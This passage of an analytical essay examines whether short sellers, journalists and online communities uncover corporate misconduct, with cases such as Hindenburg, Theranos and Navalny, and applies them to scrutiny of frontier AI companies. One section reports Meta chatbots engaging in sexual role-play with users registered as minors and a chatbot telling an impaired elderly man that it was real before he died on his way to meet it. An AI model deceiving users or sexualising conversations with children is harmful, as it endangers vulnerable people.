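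That consequence alone would do little harm to honest short sellers, but Edwin Dorsey, a former newsletter publisher who attended most of the trial, concluded that the government objects to the quick exit itself. Small firms exit quickly to escape the unlimited loss in a short sale, so a rule against it would make many investigations too risky. Frank Zhang, an accounting professor at Yale quoted in Bloomberg's *Andrew Left Found Guilty in Case That Spooked Short Sellers*, expects the verdict to "scare them into silence". Institutional Investor found that some of the institutions that fund activist short sellers were waiting for the appeal before deciding whether to continue. The judge had set sentencing for August 31, and Left intended to appeal after that. The verdict may also be thrown out because of a jury error. The jury used an old form and convicted Left of an additional charge that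 was never part of the trial, and Left asked for a mistrial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Short Seller Left Seeks Mistrial Over 'Unusual' Courtroom Error* (2026).

Hunterbrook, founded in 2024, combines a newsroom with a hedge fund and tries to be open about its financial motive. The fund sees the newsroom's investigations before publication and may trade on them. Its first large story accused the lender United Wholesale Mortgage of steering borrowers through supposedly independent brokers, and the fund had shorted the lender's shares. Critics say that such a newsroom has a reason to pick stories for their effect on prices and to leave out anything that might hurt the trade. Hunterbrook answers that it discloses its positions, and that trading profits can pay for slow investigations that subscriptions and advertising no longer support. Both points have merit. Disclosure lets readers discount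 a story, but it doesn't show them which stories the newsroom dropped.

Hunterbrook also says that its investigations rely on public information, because a fund that trades on confidential information may commit insider trading. If an employee at an AI company leaked an unpublished safety test, a newspaper could print it, but a fund that wanted to trade on it would first need to consult its lawyers. Short sellers may therefore be unable to use the evidence that outsiders most lack, even though they have the strongest financial motive to investigate.

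Hindenburg closed in January 2025, before the Left verdict. Anderson said that the firm had finished its investigations and that the work had taken over Anderson's life, but that no particular threat, health problem or personal issue prompted the decision. By Anderson's count, regulators had charged almost 100 people at least partly because of research by the firm, which had about a dozen people. One person's decision to stop therefore removed a major source of this kind of scrutiny.

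### Which AI companies can a short seller bet against?

Until recently, short sellers could bet against most frontier AI only by shorting very large companies with many other businesses, such as Alphabet (which owns Google DeepMind), Meta, Microsoft and Alibaba. Two Chinese developers, Zhipu and MiniMax, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. SpaceX, which had taken over Elon Musk's AI company xAI, listed in New York in June 2026.

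Anthropic is the most important newcomer. It filed its registration statement, the document that US law requires before a public sale of shares, on October 26 (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began on November 19, with the company worth $1.5 trillion (Scripps News, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company in the biggest IPO*, 2026). Anthropic had sold its shares at $83 each. They opened at $111.50 and had fallen to about $95 by mid-afternoon (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026), so a short seller who sold at the opening price would have been up 15 percent within hours. But a short seller with a $10 million position would have lost $3.4 million during the one-week rise described in *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026).

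Newly listed shares can also be hard to borrow. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, so it sold only about 5 percent of the company. Most of the other shares were under a lock-up, an agreement that stops employees and early investors from selling for a time. As lock-ups expire, more shares come onto the market and borrowing should become cheaper. Investing.com's *Anthropic short interest climbs as IPO lockup expiry nears* reported that short sellers were already increasing their bets. Investors often bet against a share before a lock-up ends because they expect many insiders to sell, so the increase doesn't show that they suspected misconduct.

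OpenAI remains private. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called autumn 2026 an "ill-advised moment to go public" (Garfinkle, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). By December the company expected to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

Short sellers have no practical way to bet against a private company's shares. There is no pool of shares to borrow and no exchange to trade them on, and the company can usually restrict who holds its stock. Private investors can express doubts by declining to invest. EconoTimes reported that in late 2026 OpenAI cut the amount it hoped to raise from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors had shown less interest than it expected. But an investor who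 finds damning evidence and declines to invest protects only their own money and earns nothing from telling others.

A short seller could instead bet against a listed company with a stake in OpenAI, such as Microsoft or SoftBank, or against a supplier that depends on OpenAI. But bad news about OpenAI would lower an investor's share price by less than it lowers OpenAI's value. If the stake makes up a tenth of the investor's value and OpenAI loses a fifth of its own, the investor's shares should fall by about 2 percent. In the earlier example, even a 5 percent fall was too small to pay for an investigation. Betting against a company that sells mostly to OpenAI would be more promising if the news hurt that company badly.

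### Why a safety failure may not move the share price

Short sellers can bet against an AI company once its shares are listed, but they profit from exposing misconduct only if it costs shareholders money. When an AI system harms people outside the company, the share price reflects only the part of the harm that the company will have to pay for, through damages, fines, lost customers or new restrictions.

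Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion conceals a flaw that does $10 billion of harm to outsiders, and investors expect courts to make it pay for 5 percent of that harm. If the flaw came to light, the company's value would fall by $500 million, or 0.03 percent. A short seller with a $10 million position would gain about $3,300 but pay $25,000 to borrow the shares for a month at 3 percent a year, so the trade would lose money. Anthropic's rise in a single week was about a thousand times as large as the 0.03 percent fall in this example.

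Some safety misconduct may raise the share price. A company that skips a promised test can release its model earlier, and investors who learn of this may care more about the earlier sales than the broken promise. Investors do react when an error suggests a company is losing to its rivals. In February 2023 Google's chatbot Bard gave a wrong answer about a space telescope in a promotional video, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in one day. The mistake harmed nobody, but it came while investors were worried that Google had fallen behind OpenAI.

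A company's share price would respond much more to a safety failure that threatened its business, for example if a regulator suspended a product or large customers left after an accident. That possibility would give short sellers a reason to look for hidden flaws before an accident happened. But their profit would depend on how regulators or customers reacted, as well as on whether they were right about the flaw.

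Listing also helps scrutiny because a listed company has to publish more. In the United States it must file audited annual accounts and quarterly reports, disclose certain events within days, and describe the main risks to its business. Journalists and volunteer researchers can use these documents too, for example to compare what a developer tells investors about its safety testing with what it publishes in its system cards. If the two conflict, shareholders may be able to sue.

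They would have to show that the false statement was material. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The US Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the importance of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. A 1 percent chance of an accident that would cost a company $100 billion has an expected cost of $1 billion, which is less than a thousandth of $1.5 trillion. A court might still find the risk important because the possible loss is so large. A false statement about a danger could therefore be material even if the danger is too unlikely to interest a short seller.

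A company takes less legal risk by staying silent than by making a false statement. In *Macquarie v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court ruled that investors cannot sue under the main anti-fraud rule over an omission that leaves no other statement misleading. A developer that tells investors it tests every model before release takes a legal risk if it skips a test, and it could largely avoid that risk by saying nothing about testing. The threat of lawsuits may therefore make safety statements more accurate, but also fewer and vaguer.

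### The closest cases so far

Short sellers have already targeted companies that supply the AI industry. In August 2024 Hindenburg accused Super Micro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips, of manipulating its accounts, hiding dealings with related companies and letting its products reach Russia despite export controls. Hindenburg had interviewed former employees and searched trade records and lawsuits. Super Micro had paid $17.5 million in 2020 to settle an earlier SEC accounting case.

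The day after the report, Super Micro said it would delay its annual accounts, and its shares fell by about a fifth. In October its auditor, Ernst & Young, resigned, saying it could no longer rely on what management told it. A special committee of the board then investigated and said in December that it had found no evidence of fraud, though it recommended a new chief financial officer. Super Micro hired another auditor and filed its overdue accounts in February 2025 without correcting its accounts for earlier years.

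This case is hard to judge. The committee rejected the most serious suspicion, but the board had appointed it, and the auditor, Ernst & Young, had full access to the books and found reason to resign. Ernst & Young had raised concerns with the board in July, before Hindenburg published its report, so the report did not cause everything that followed. But it gave investors a reason to press for answers, and the company changed some of its management and controls.

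In November 2025 Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against US mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis, accused the large cloud companies of overstating their profits by spreading the cost of AI chips over too many years. A company that expects a $30,000 chip to last six years books a cost of $5,000 a year, but if the chip is obsolete after three, the true cost is $10,000 a year. Burry estimated that the industry would understate its costs by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. The companies publish the lifetimes they assume, so anyone could check the arithmetic, but nobody could yet know how long the chips would stay useful. Choosing an optimistic lifetime is usually legal.

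In both cases the accusers started with financial accounts and trade records. If an AI company weakened a safety test, those records would not show it. To find out, a short seller would need an expert who can test the model from outside or an employee willing to talk. The bet would then depend on whether shareholders cared.

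## Do journalists find and deter misconduct?

A newspaper can publish a story about a weakened safety test whether or not shareholders care about it, and it can print a leaked document that a fund could not safely trade on. Dyck and colleagues credited the media with exposing about one in eight of the frauds that outsiders or employees brought to light, including many of the largest. But a newspaper has little reason to spend months on a story that few people will read, and much business reporting repeats what others have found.

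### How often the press is first

*The Press as a Watchdog for Accounting Fraud* (Miller, 2006) examined 263 accounting frauds that the SEC confirmed between 1987 and 2002. Miller searched the archives of nearly 8,000 publications for articles that alleged wrongdoing before the company or the SEC had announced anything, and found them for 75 of the frauds (29 percent).

Most of these articles passed on an analyst's doubts or described a lawsuit. Reporters did original work, largely from non-public sources, in just over a tenth of all 263 cases, according to CJR's *How often does the press beat the SEC to accounting fraud stories?* (2007). That is close to the share Dyck and colleagues found. In one of Miller's cases, Herb Greenberg, a columnist at the San Francisco Chronicle, noticed an advertisement for specialised computer equipment at liquidation prices. He rang the number and reached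 a Silicon Valley company that was quietly closing a line of business while telling the public how well it was doing.

Share prices fell by an average of 12.6 percent when an article contained new information and hardly moved when it repeated old information. Repetition may still do some good by informing customers and politicians, who seldom read analysts' notes, but share prices don't measure that benefit.

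A few people did much of this work. The Wall Street Journal and its sister news service accounted for 14 of the 75 cases. The San Francisco Chronicle came next with six, and Greenberg wrote five of them. Local publications had 23 and trade publications 7, while the New York Times and USA Today had one each. (The archive held only 90 days of the Times, so its count is probably too low.)

The 29 percent figure may overstate how much fraud the press finds. CJR cites an SEC official who said in the early 1990s that about a third of the agency's leads came from the financial press. A fraud that reporters wrote about was therefore more likely to end up in Miller's sample than one that nobody noticed. The study also leaves out false alarms, so it does not measure how often press accusations are right. The 75 cases over 16 years amount to about five a year, in a country with more than 5,000 listed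 companies.

### Whether coverage leads to a correction

Lawyers and investors seem to act on what newspapers print. In 2006 the Wall Street Journal reported that many companies had backdated their executives' stock options, pretending to have granted them on an earlier day when the share price was lower. *Does Media Coverage Cause Meritorious Shareholder Litigation?* (2021) found that shareholders were more likely to sue companies that the Journal discussed in detail, largely because those articles contained new information. They were less likely to sue companies that had probably backdated just as often but that the Journal had not reported as backdaters.

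It is harder to show that coverage makes a company correct its misconduct, because newspapers may prefer to cover abuses that have already caused an outcry. The outcry could then have caused both the coverage and the correction.

In a 2008 study of Russia, Dyck, Zingales and Natalya Volchkova avoided this problem. Between 1999 and 2002, the people who controlled Russian companies often cheated small shareholders, for example by issuing cheap new shares to their allies. The Hermitage fund, run by the investor William Browder, lobbied British and American newspapers to write about these abuses, and had most reason to do so when it owned shares in the company. The fund had chosen its holdings at the start of the period, before it could know which abuses would be easy to reverse, so the researchers used those holdings to isolate the coverage that came from its lobbying. That coverage made companies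 more likely to reverse a violation.

To illustrate the method with invented numbers, suppose that violations at companies in the fund's portfolio get three articles each and 40 percent are reversed, while violations at other companies get one article each and 30 percent are reversed. Two extra articles then accompany a reversal rate that is 10 percentage points higher, so each extra article raises the chance of a reversal by 5 points.

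This reasoning holds only if the fund's ownership affected reversals solely through the press. But a fund that owns shares can also sue, vote and complain to regulators, and Hermitage readily did all three. If it fought harder in court over companies it owned shares in, the method would attribute to press coverage some reversals that lawsuits helped cause. The researchers think the coverage worked partly by damaging the companies' reputation abroad and partly by forcing Russian regulators to act, both of which depend on other people having leverage over the companies.

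Coverage does not always have this effect. *When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) cites a study which found that companies did not change executive pay after the press covered it.

### What happens when a newspaper closes

Heese and colleagues have the best evidence on deterrence. If a local newspaper deters misconduct, companies should behave worse after it closes. They studied 33 closures of US daily newspapers between 2003 and 2015, which affected 1,357 plants, shops and other facilities of listed companies in 49 counties. They estimated the effect of a closure by comparing the change in penalties at these facilities, from the three years before to the three years after, with the change at facilities whose local newspaper had not closed.

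After a newspaper closed, violations rose by 1.1 percent and penalties by 15.2 percent. The extra penalties came to an estimated $1.2 million over three years for the average closure, which affected 41 facilities. These figures include only violations that federal agencies detected and punished. A closed newspaper can no longer alert agencies to violations, so the recorded numbers should have fallen if companies had behaved as before.

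Three findings suggest that newspaper closures themselves increased misconduct, rather than a declining local economy causing both. Violations rose mainly at well-known companies, which newspapers watch most closely, and not at less visible companies in the same counties. They also rose mainly in counties that had only one newspaper. Finally, closures traced to Craigslist, a website that took classified advertising away from newspapers, also led to more misconduct.

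The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. The average facility had only 0.16 violations a year, so most had no penalty in most years. Because a percentage change from zero is undefined, the researchers used the logarithm of one plus the penalty in dollars. On this scale, going from no penalty to a $15,000 penalty is an increase of 9.6. The increase would have been 2.8 if they had measured penalties in thousands of dollars, so the estimated percentage depends partly on the unit. They report that the results hold with a method that does not need this adjustment.

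More than half of the violations concerned workplace safety, and the median penalty was about $15,000. Most came from everyday decisions at a plant or shop, where a federal inspector may catch the violation even if no reporter does. The finding is weaker evidence about a decision at an AI company's headquarters to shorten a safety test, which no inspector would check. Losing one outlet would probably also matter less to scrutiny of frontier AI companies, because so many other outlets cover them. In *When the Headlines Fade, the Story Goes On*, journalists said that national newspapers, analysts and rating agencies can partly replace a local newspaper's scrutiny.

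### Theranos

Short sellers could not bet against Theranos because it was a private company. The Californian firm claimed to run a full range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood. It began selling tests in Walgreens drugstores in 2013, and by late 2014 investors valued it at $9 billion, but the technology did not work. The SEC accused the company of raising more than $700 million by deceiving investors (*Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud*, 2018).

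Newspapers and magazines had helped make Theranos famous. In 2013 a Wall Street Journal opinion writer took the claims of its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, at face value, and a Fortune cover story followed in June 2014. When people asked to see the machine, the company said that rivals might steal its trade secrets. Board members, investors and journalists accepted this explanation, according to an interview with the Journal reporter John Carreyrou in MPR News' *On the 'Bad Blood' of Theranos* (2018).

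Carreyrou became suspicious in late 2014, when a profile in the New Yorker called Holmes's explanation of the chemistry "comically vague". A few weeks later he got a tip from a pathologist who wrote a blog about the laboratory industry. In February 2015 Theranos's former laboratory director, Adam Rosendorff, began talking to him in confidence. Two other former employees, Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, corroborated his account, and Carreyrou has said that he could not have broken the story without these three (Dark Daily, 2022). Former employees also let him review documents. Carreyrou had his own blood tested by Theranos and by a conventional laboratory, and some of the results disagreed.

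Theranos had hired David Boies, one of the best-known litigators in the United States. Carreyrou says in WHYY's *Tough times for Silicon Valley’s diagnostic wunderkind and her multi-billion dollar company* that Theranos threatened his sources with lawsuits for about six months before publication. Some doctors in Arizona said that the company's president, Ramesh Balwani, had pressed them to take back what they had told Carreyrou. Shultz said that Theranos hired private investigators to follow him, and KQED reported that he and his family spent more than $400,000 on legal fees.

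The company put off Carreyrou's requests for an interview and a laboratory tour for about two months. It then sent seven people, four of them lawyers, to the newsroom for a heated five-hour meeting (Burns, 2018, *When pursuing investigative pieces, Wall Street Journal reporter suggests getting legal advice*). Carreyrou had told the newspaper's own lawyer about the story within weeks of finding his main source. He recommends this to other reporters because a lawyer who hears of a story at the last moment may want to delay it.

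The first article appeared on October 15, 2015, ten months after Carreyrou started work and two years after the tests had gone on sale. Within about a year of publication, Theranos voided two years of results from its machine, Walgreens ended the partnership and federal regulators decided to shut the company's California laboratory, according to the Journal's own account in the Reynolds Center's *How they did it* (2016). A jury convicted Holmes of defrauding investors in 2022. She was sentenced to about 11 years and is due to move to a halfway house in 2027 (Lindsay, 2026, *Elizabeth Holmes to Be Released From Prison and Sent to Halfway House*).

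The Journal deserves only part of the credit. Cheung had complained to federal laboratory regulators in September 2015, and they began an inspection before the first article came out. But Shultz had earlier complained to Holmes and then, under an alias, to New York State, and Theranos kept selling tests. Without the publicity, Walgreens probably would not have left as soon as it did.

A frontier AI company could use many of the same defences as Theranos, and its claim to have trade secrets would be more convincing. Carreyrou could compare a Theranos result with one from another laboratory, but a reporter who hears that a developer cut short an internal safety test has no outside result to check and would depend even more on insiders like Rosendorff. Few outlets could pay for ten months of work and a fight with lawyers such as Boies.

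### How a company can keep a story out of the news

In economics, media capture means that the subject of a story can influence whether and how news organisations report it. The best-known model, from Timothy Besley and Andrea Prat's *Handcuffs for the Grabbing Hand?* (2006), deals with governments, but much of the reasoning also applies to companies.

Suppose a government wants to suppress a scandal, and any newspaper that printed it alone would earn an extra 10 from new readers. If only one newspaper knows about the scandal, the government can buy its silence for 10. If five know, the government has to pay 10 to each, or 50 in total, because each would have the story to itself if the other four stayed quiet. The government is therefore less likely to capture the press as the number of independent newspapers grows. Silence also costs more when the scandal would attract more readers, or when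 the government has no convenient way to pay. The government can easily influence a newspaper whose owner needs a government licence for another business.

In the model, every newspaper has the evidence. In practice, a leaked document often reaches only one reporter, so the company has to win over only one newspaper. But if that newspaper drops the story, the source can take the document to another, which restores competition between newspapers.

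Advertising is a common way for companies to pay for favourable coverage. Gurun and Butler (2012), cited by Heese and colleagues, found that local newspapers write more favourably about local companies, and traced this to the companies' advertising. Heese and colleagues also mention that the local press was reluctant to criticise the chemical company DuPont over an environmental scandal. Graham Beattie and colleagues' (2021) study of car recalls is closer to AI safety because it concerns dangerous products. It found that US newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had bought more advertising from them. The bias was weaker where newspapers competed for readers, as Besley and Prat's model would suggest.

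An owner with a conflict of interest does not always suppress a story. Rupert Murdoch's company owned the Wall Street Journal, and Murdoch was also one of the biggest investors in Theranos. According to Business Insider, Elizabeth Holmes met Murdoch hoping he would stop the Journal's Theranos story, but he never intervened.

### What AI companies pay to news organisations

AI companies now pay many publishers for the use of their articles. OpenAI has signed agreements with the Associated Press, Axel Springer, the Financial Times and Condé Nast, among others. Its 2024 agreement with News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, was reportedly worth more than $250 million over five years. Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, reportedly agreed in 2025 to pay the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year.

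These sums are small next to the publishers' other income. The News Corp agreement comes to about half a percent of the company's annual revenue, and Amazon's payments are about 1 percent of the Times's annual revenue. Local newspapers in the United States, by comparison, get about 60 percent of their revenue from advertising. A payment worth 1 percent of revenue should give an AI company much less influence than advertisers have, though it could matter more to a publisher that is losing money.

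Other ties could make coverage more hostile. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training AI models on its articles without permission. Companies being sued by a newspaper can dismiss its critical articles, even accurate ones, as part of the dispute. Ownership creates further conflicts. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, bought the Washington Post in 2013. The Post has also licensed its articles to OpenAI.

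Philanthropists pay for some of the specialist reporting. The AI newsletter Transformer discloses in *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that its primary funder is Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving has also given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups that work on the effects of advanced AI. Its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic. A newsletter with such a funder might be too hard on AI companies in general and too soft on Anthropic or on other groups that Coefficient Giving funds. The article criticises those groups at length, which is some evidence of independence. AI companies also fund journalism. In 2023 OpenAI donated $5 million to the American Journalism Project, which supports local news.

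No study seems to have measured whether any of these ties changes what publishers print about AI. Researchers could compare each publisher's coverage before and after an agreement with coverage at publishers that signed none, much as Heese and colleagues did with closures. The result would be hard to interpret because publishers that already think well of AI may be quicker to sign. Most large publishers also now either sell articles to an AI company or are suing one, which leaves few for comparison.

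Individual cases suggest licensing agreements do not stop large investigations. Vox reported on OpenAI's restrictive exit agreements in the same month that Vox's parent company signed a licensing agreement with OpenAI. Reuters began selling its news to Meta for use in Meta's chatbot in October 2024, and was still doing so when it published the most damaging story yet about the chatbot. These cases cannot show how many smaller stories editors decided not to pursue.

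### Meta's rules for chatbots that talk with children

In April 2025 Jeff Horwitz, then at the Wall Street Journal, reported that Meta's chatbots had taken part in sexual role-play with users registered as minors when the Journal tested them. Meta called the tests contrived but tightened some restrictions. After moving to Reuters, Horwitz obtained Meta's own rules for its chatbots.

On August 14, 2025, Reuters reported on *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*, a Meta document of more than 200 pages that set out which replies the people who build and train its chatbots should treat as acceptable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist. The rules allowed "romantic or sensual" conversations with a child, but did not allow a chatbot to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They also allowed chatbots to produce false information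 as long as they labelled it as untrue, and to help a user argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people. The same day, Reuters reported that a cognitively impaired 76-year-old man had suffered a fatal fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that had told him it was real.

Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. It said that the passages about romantic conversations with children were mistaken and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them. The first correction therefore came before publication. Meta also admitted enforcing its policies inconsistently. It had not changed some other passages that Reuters had pointed out, and it declined to release the revised rules.

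It was not clear that Meta had broken any law, but it had concealed a serious risk to children. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation the next day. Later in August, 44 state attorneys general wrote to Meta and other AI companies about child safety. At the end of the month, Meta said it would train its chatbots to avoid romantic conversations with teenagers and not to talk with them about suicide or self-harm. In September, the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Alphabet, to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. In January 2026, Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters while it worked on a new version.

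Reuters was only partly responsible for this. Parents had already sued Character.AI and would soon sue OpenAI over the deaths of their children, so politicians had other reasons to act. But Meta made its first change in direct response to the reporter's questions, and the document made a difference that the April tests had not. A company can hardly blame testers for rules that its own lawyers approved, as it can when a chatbot gives a strange reply.

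The story was also unusually easy to understand. Readers don't need technical knowledge to object to a chatbot that flirts with a child, and millions of voters have children. A leaked rule about how much a model may improve before the company must repeat a test for biological weapons might involve a greater danger, but fewer readers would see why it mattered. Even in Meta's case, outsiders could check whether the chatbots followed the new rules only by testing them again.

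### Whether reporters adopt the companies' view of AI

Critics have long complained that journalists write about AI in the terms its makers prefer. J. Scott Brennen, Philip Howard and Rasmus Kleis Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018) examined 760 articles in six British news outlets. Nearly 60 percent were about companies' products, initiatives or announcements. A third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. The study predates ChatGPT, so it may not describe today's coverage.

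A more recent complaint, from Transformer, is that AI companies warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the people who can prevent it. Newport (2026), in *It's Time to Investigate the AI Labs*, objects that a few private companies "dictate how we're supposed to feel about A.I." and that talk about "AI" in general distracts from the specific, risky experiments these companies run. If so, a reporter may spend an interview on the chance of human extinction without asking whether the company ran last month's safety test.

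But Newport published this argument as an opinion piece in the New York Times and links to several other critical pieces that the Times ran that month, so the companies evidently do not control the discussion there. Reporters also have to cover what companies announce, because the companies know most about their own systems. Public warnings can also help critics, because a company that has said its models could cause a catastrophe will find it hard to explain why it skipped a test.

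The complaint is more convincing when it concerns access. Companies decide who gets interviews and early use of a new model, and a reporter who needs these every few weeks has a reason to stay on good terms with them. The journalists Holmes gave interviews to mostly wrote admiring profiles. Carreyrou first became suspicious when he read one of those profiles, and he did not get an interview before he published.

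## Do online communities find and deter misconduct?

Users of a chatbot can test it without talking to the company that built it, post what they find and ask strangers to try the same thing. Their numbers also make rare faults more likely to be found. If one user in a million would recognise a particular fault and post about it, a company with 1,000 testers would have a 0.1 percent chance of hearing about it before release, but with 500 million users it could expect about 500 posts. A crowd of that size also includes nurses, statisticians and people who have cared for a relative with psychosis, who may notice things that a software tester would not.

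Mistaken complaints multiply in the same way. If one user in 100,000 posts one, the 500 correct posts are mixed in with 5,000 wrong ones, and someone has to tell them apart. If anyone can check a complaint in five minutes, checking all 5,500 takes about 460 hours, which volunteers could split up and finish in an evening. If each complaint needs a week of investigation, checking them all would take one person more than a century.

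Online communities are poorly suited to slow investigations. Usually no editor or lawyer checks a post before it appears, and a pseudonymous author loses little by being wrong. Attention also moves on quickly. *The Monitoring Role of Social Media* (Heese and Pacelli) cites an estimate that popular web content has a half-life of about one day.

Even so, crowds sometimes know things that professionals miss. Condie and Moon (2025), in *#Fail*, measured pessimism about 3,706 US companies in financial difficulty in posts on Twitter and the investor site StockTwits. Companies with gloomier posts were more likely to fail within a year, even after the researchers allowed for short selling and other market signals. The posts had almost no connection with auditors' warnings that a company might not survive, so the crowd was not just repeating the auditors. But the link between pessimism and failure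 was small. A one-standard-deviation rise in pessimism went with a 0.06 percentage point higher chance of failure, about 7 percent of the average failure rate. The study also looked at financial failure rather than misconduct.

### Share prices and managers

The best evidence that one person writing online can lower a company's share price comes from Russia. Alexei Navalny, later the country's leading opposition politician, began blogging about corruption in state-controlled companies in 2008. *Social Media and Corruption* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Sonin, 2018) examines how share prices moved within the day a post appeared. Comparing a company only with itself on the same day rules out news that affected its shares all day as an explanation. The paper also looks separately at posts on stories that no other outlet had covered yet.

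When Navalny posted about a company, its share price fell within three hours. The effect over the day was 0.33 percentage points, and up to 1.26 points when a post mentioned the company at least five times, according to the American Economic Association's *Holding corrupt institutions accountable* (2018). The losses also lasted. VoxEU's *Social media and corruption*, the researchers' summary, reports that an investor who kept betting against the companies Navalny had recently written about would have beaten the market over three and a half years. By contrast, prices recovered sharply after the pseudonymous attacks in Mitts's study.

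Navalny might have saved his posts for days when a company was already in trouble. Hacker attacks make it possible to test this, because they sometimes shut down the whole blogging platform for hours and kept him from posting. If he had been waiting for bad days, some of them would have fallen during the outages, and companies would have done worse on outage days than on days when he chose not to write. The study found no difference between the two.

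The lower share prices lost money for the small shareholders Navalny was trying to protect, and did not themselves correct any misconduct. The companies he targeted were more likely to change their managers afterwards and had fewer conflicts with small shareholders. Enikolopov describes this as a correlation and does not claim that the blog caused the changes.

One company did visibly change its conduct. The pipeline operator Transneft spent more on charity in 2008 than on capital investment, but refused to name the recipients. Navalny asked leading Russian charities whether they had received any of the money, and none said they had. In 2011 Transneft began to disclose where its donations went.

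Navalny's success is notable because the 2008 study of Russian companies by Dyck and colleagues had found that coverage in the Russian-language press had no effect on abuses, while coverage in the international press did. But he was not a typical blogger. He was a lawyer who owned small stakes in these companies and used his rights as a shareholder to demand documents. He also took risks few volunteers would accept, surviving a poisoning in 2020 and dying in an Arctic prison in 2024.

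### Whether companies behave better

Heese and Pacelli measured conduct more directly, with a natural experiment. 3G was the first mobile network fast enough for people to use social media comfortably on their phones, and it reached different parts of the United States at different times. They studied 10,590 plants, shops and other facilities of listed companies in the three years before and after 3G reached the area. They compared the change in conduct with the change at facilities in the same state that did not have 3G yet.

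Penalties for violations fell by 13 percent, and the number of violations by 1.8 percent. The second figure is less modest than it looks, because the researchers measured the change in one plus the number of violations. The average facility had only 0.17 violations a year. A fall of 1.8 percent on that scale is about 0.02 violations a year, or roughly one in eight. (The penalty figure depends on the unit of measurement, as it did in the study of newspaper closures, which Heese also led.)

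Social media plausibly explains the improvement. Tweets from an area rose sharply once 3G arrived, and the improvement was larger at companies with many Twitter followers. Only non-financial violations fell, and most of these were breaches of workplace safety rules, which an employee with a phone can often film. The data contained just 255 financial violations, too few to rule out a modest effect.

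When 3G reached one of a company's facilities, the others did not improve. Managers apparently improved conduct only where people could now film, without changing company-wide policy. This is discouraging for AI safety, which depends mostly on decisions at headquarters. The fall in penalties was also smaller over all later years, at 4.6 percent, than over the first three.

Alexander Dyck, who led the fraud research described earlier, raised further doubts when he discussed a draft of the study. According to Dyck (2022), the most common violation in *Social Media and Corporate Misconduct* appears to carry a fine of about $5,000, while 0.6 percent of violations account for almost half of all penalties. Perhaps, then, social media "catches things that don't matter (much)". The estimates nearly halved when the researchers allowed for trends within each industry. Dyck also pointed out that social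 media took advertising away from newspapers, which deter misconduct too, so the net benefit may be smaller than the study suggests.

Employees can also put pressure on a company by reviewing it anonymously on the website Glassdoor. Companies received their first Glassdoor reviews at different times, and *The Disciplinary Effect of Social Media* (Dube and Zhu, 2021) used this to compare companies before and after their first review. Ratings of how companies treated their staff improved afterwards. The study covered more than 2,700 companies, and only those whose first reviews were negative improved, according to the Gabelli School's *Svenja Dube, PhD, Assistant Professor of Accounting and Taxation*. The improvement was also concentrated in companies that rely heavily on labour, presumably because bad reviews make it harder for them to hire.

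Dube and Zhu's reliance on corporate social responsibility scores is a weakness, because companies also began to disclose more about their workplaces, and some of the better scores may reflect better publicity. *Employee Online Reviews and Corporate Wage Theft* uses 3.2 million Glassdoor reviews to study actual law-breaking, and finds that companies withheld less pay from their staff after employees complained about it on the site. But the same companies tended to misreport their finances more, so some managers may have shifted to misconduct that employees were less likely to see.

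Managers read what strangers write about them. Cookson, Niessner and Schiller, in *Can Social Media Inform Corporate Decisions*, studied 6,438 mergers that US companies announced between 2010 and 2021. When the reaction on StockTwits was one standard deviation more negative than usual, the chance that the merger would fall through rose by 0.64 percentage points, about a sixth of the average chance of about 4 percent. Share prices, news coverage and analysts' recommendations did not explain the increase.

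Cookson and colleagues conclude that managers were learning from the posts. If the posts had instead worked by shaming managers, they should have mattered most for bad deals and at companies with weak boards, but they did not. Long posts about a company's business predicted withdrawals, while short posts and memes did not. This suggests that some online analysis is good, but it is little evidence of deterrence, because a manager who skips a safety test doesn't need a stranger's post to learn about it.

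### False accusations and machine-written posts

On July 11, 2018, an author who called himself Rota Fortunae published an article on Seeking Alpha, a website for investors. It claimed that Farmland Partners, a company that owns US farmland, might have invented most of its earnings and could become insolvent. The company's shares fell 39 percent that day, a loss of as much as $115 million.

The author was Quinton Mathews, who ran a one-person research business in Texas. He had bought options that would pay off only if the share price fell sharply soon after publication. Institutional Investor's *Stunning Confessions of a Short Seller* reported that his biggest client, the hedge fund Sabrepoint, had asked him to research Farmland and paid him more than $100,000 in 2018. Sabrepoint denies any part in the article, and a judge found no evidence that it controlled what he wrote. Farmland sued,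 and Mathews stayed anonymous for almost two years of the proceedings.

In June 2021 he admitted that many of the article's key statements were wrong. He agreed to pay Farmland a multiple of his profits, according to Reuters' *'I regret any harm:' Short seller compensates target in rare move*. Seeking Alpha then removed his articles, though a former editor had said its staff vetted every post. Farmland's share price took more than two years to recover. In April 2025, the Texas Supreme Court allowed Farmland's case against Sabrepoint to continue (Brewer (2025), in *Texas High Court Keeps Alive REIT's 'Short And Distort' Suit*).

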